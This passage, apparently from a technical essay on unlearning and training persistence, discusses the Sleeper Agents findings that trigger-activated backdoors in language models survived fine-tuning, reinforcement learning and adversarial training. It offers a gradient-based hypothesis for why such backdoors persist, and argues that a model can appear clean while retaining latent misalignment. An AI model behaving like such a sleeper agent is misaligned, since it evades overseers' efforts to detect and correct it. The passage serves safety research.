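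### Behaviour that training put in

The same reasoning applies to behaviours. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They reported that this backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Those training runs were limited in length, so they don't show what would happen in the long run.

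Unlearning also trains a model not to produce the forgotten material, and in the experiments above a little more training often reversed this behaviour. Siddiqui and colleagues cite similar findings for safety training, which fine-tuning on harmless data can undo. So some trained-in behaviours disappear easily while others survive attempts to remove them.

The difference may depend partly on whether later training changes the weights behind the behaviour. Suppression usually shares weights with the retained material, so training on that material can reverse it. A backdoor acts only on inputs with the trigger. If later training contains no such inputs, the gradients may barely change the weights behind the backdoor, as descent on the retained example never changed $b$ in the two-parameter model. Weight decay or changing data might still gradually remove it, as happened with the benchmark questions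 that Bordt and colleagues inserted early in training. A network's weights overlap more than those of the two-parameter model, so this is a hypothesis about backdoors and doesn't predict how long one would last.

Broad misalignment, meaning bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects, should be easier to change in a model's outputs. It appears on ordinary prompts, so training on good answers produces gradients against it. But the Korean and arithmetic experiments show that a model can match a clean model's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn what it had lost much faster than the clean model learns it. A model that has stopped misbehaving could likewise keep most of what produced the behaviour. Testing for this would require giving the same further training to a model that never had the behaviour and comparing the two.
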